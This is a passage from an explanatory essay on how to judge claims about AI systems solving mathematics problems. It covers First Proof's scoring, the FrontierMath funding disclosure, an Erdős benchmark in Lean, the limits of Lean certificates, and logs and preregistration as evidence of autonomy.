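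*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the second and third rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed. Between those rounds, the OpenAI model rose from five solved problems to seven and ProofCouncil rose from six to nine, but First Proof's own press release states that each solved two more than before. First Proof may have included in ProofCouncil's earlier total problem 6, which the editors thought it would probably have solved without the server errors. Outsiders can spot the discrepancy because the organizers published every decision in June.

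Once the solutions are public, the problems are less useful as a test. The developers of another harness, Ansatz, later tested it themselves on the third-round problems. They hid the intended answers from it and had a second language model compare its results with the published ones. They acknowledged that this comparison did not check whether the proofs were valid.

### Who pays the evaluator

An independent evaluator also has to disclose its funding and who has seen the test. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, had produced the benchmark. The following month, a contractor for Epoch complained online that mathematicians who wrote problems for the benchmark had not known that OpenAI was paying for the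 work.

Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized and said that OpenAI's contract had prevented the institute from disclosing the funding until the day of the o3 announcement. Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that Besiroglu also confirmed OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch and OpenAI had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on them. Gary Marcus called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful".

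This did not show that OpenAI had trained on the problems, but readers had assumed the test was entirely new to OpenAI and needed to know that it wasn't. Even a developer that keeps a promise not to train on the problems could, for example, compare several versions of a model or harness on them and announce the one that scored best.

Epoch also had a separate set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, which was a better safeguard than the verbal agreement. If a model does much worse on the unseen problems, its developer may have benefited from access to the others. But if the unseen set is too small, a moderate advantage could go unnoticed. For example, if a model's true success rate is 25%, its score on 50 problems will usually fall between about 13% and 37%.

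First Proof also takes money from the companies it tests, including unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic. It discloses this in its reports and says it does not use the donations to pay its editors or directors. Readers may still worry that an evaluator will want to please its donors, but they can take the donations into account and check the published solutions and grades themselves.

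Epoch's newer benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), is more transparent about attempts and conditions. It tested five AI systems on 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Each system worked without human guidance in the same published harness, with a budget of $300 per problem, and had to produce a proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and the others solved none.

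Adamczewski and Bloom designed their benchmark partly in response to a lecture in which Terence Tao listed common gaps in the evidence about AI mathematics. Companies announce successes but not failures, leave out costs, and don't make clear how much people guided the system. It can also be hard to tell how much of a solution was already in the literature, and Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their benchmark does not solve this last problem.

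The 3% is not comparable to the rate of about 9% in OpenAI's October release, because Bloom chose the 68 problems for their interest and difficulty, and OpenAI used an unreleased model on a different set. The Epoch figure has the advantage that readers know what it measures.

### What a Lean certificate settles

A Lean certificate is extremely strong evidence that a proof establishes its formal statement, but that statement may not mean what the announcement claims.

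Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If somebody formalized it but wrote "p or q is prime" instead of "p and q are prime", the new statement would have a one-line proof, because every such number is 2 plus something and 2 is prime. Lean would correctly accept that proof, although the proof has nothing to do with the difficulty of the conjecture.

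*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports a dispute over whether the formal statement in OpenAI's September Navier–Stokes proof faithfully captured the informal one. The proof has about 230,000 lines, but a mathematician can judge this by reading only the final statement and the definitions it depends on. It helps if somebody else wrote these in advance. For example, Lean's shared library already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had proved it.

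A certificate may also cover only part of a result. ProofCouncil improved a bound in Erdős problem 539, which concerns the size of a set of fractions formed from n whole numbers. Schmitt and colleagues used Lean to verify that the smallest possible size grows roughly like the square root of n. They state that a sharper version of their upper bound has only an ordinary written proof, so a headline calling the whole theorem "verified in Lean" would have been wrong.

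The same problem shows why a certificate can't establish who deserves credit. The mathematicians Béla Bollobás and Imre Leader had announced an improvement years earlier but apparently never published it. Schmitt and colleagues found the abstracts of Leader's talks, which they could not have discovered by checking a proof in Lean, and made no claim to have been first.

A certificate also doesn't show how much of a proof came from AI. It could be the same if a mathematician had supplied every idea and a model had only translated the argument into Lean. During the Navier–Stokes dispute, the mathematician Olga Holtz wrote more generally that Lean verification "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit" (quoted in Torres, 2026, *No. 025*).

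### Evidence for an autonomy claim

Complete, time-stamped logs are the most direct evidence that nobody helped during a run. They should include every prompt, reply and failed attempt. To show that nobody has edited the logs later, a laboratory can publish a cryptographic hash of them as soon as the run ends. The hash is a short code calculated from the logs, and changing even one character in them would almost certainly change the code.

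A hash can't show that the log was complete. The laboratory could have left out 40 failed runs or edited the log before calculating the hash. Computing bills provide a partial check. If the log shows eight runs but the charges would cover 48, something is missing. An outsider can make this comparison only if another company sold the computing, because a laboratory that uses its own machines has no independent bills.

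Even a complete log of a model's final run can't show where every idea came from, because it doesn't cover training. Torres's newsletter describes a complaint by the mathematicians Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun, who believe that OpenAI's model absorbed their ChatGPT conversations about a group theory problem before it produced a proof. They have not established this. If it were true, the log could still show the model working entirely alone. An outsider would need records of what the company used for training to investigate.

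A laboratory can also register its method before it starts. It would deposit the problem, prompt, harness code, model version and maximum number of runs with an outside body, and commit to publishing the result whatever happens. Registration prevents the laboratory from changing the rules after seeing the results. However, it could have tried the problem privately beforehand and put the best idea from those attempts into the registered prompt. It could also register 100 projects and publicize only the three that worked, so the outside body should publish the full list.

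An outside operator offers the best protection against help during the run, because the developers do not run the system themselves. First Proof's arrangement still depends partly on trust. The harnesses had internet access to call the models, which ran on company servers that the organizers could not inspect. In principle, a harness could send a question to a person instead of a model. ProofCouncil's published software now includes this option for mathematicians who want to guide it. Publishing the code and logs makes such a trick much riskier, and there is no sign that anyone tried it.

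Once a company has announced a proof, an outside operator usually can't test the system on it, because the model may find the proof online or have learned it in training. The operator can give the same system new problems instead. If it solves several of similar difficulty, the company's account becomes more believable, but this does not prove that the system found the original proof alone. To establish that, readers still need the records of the original run and someone outside the company who has examined them.
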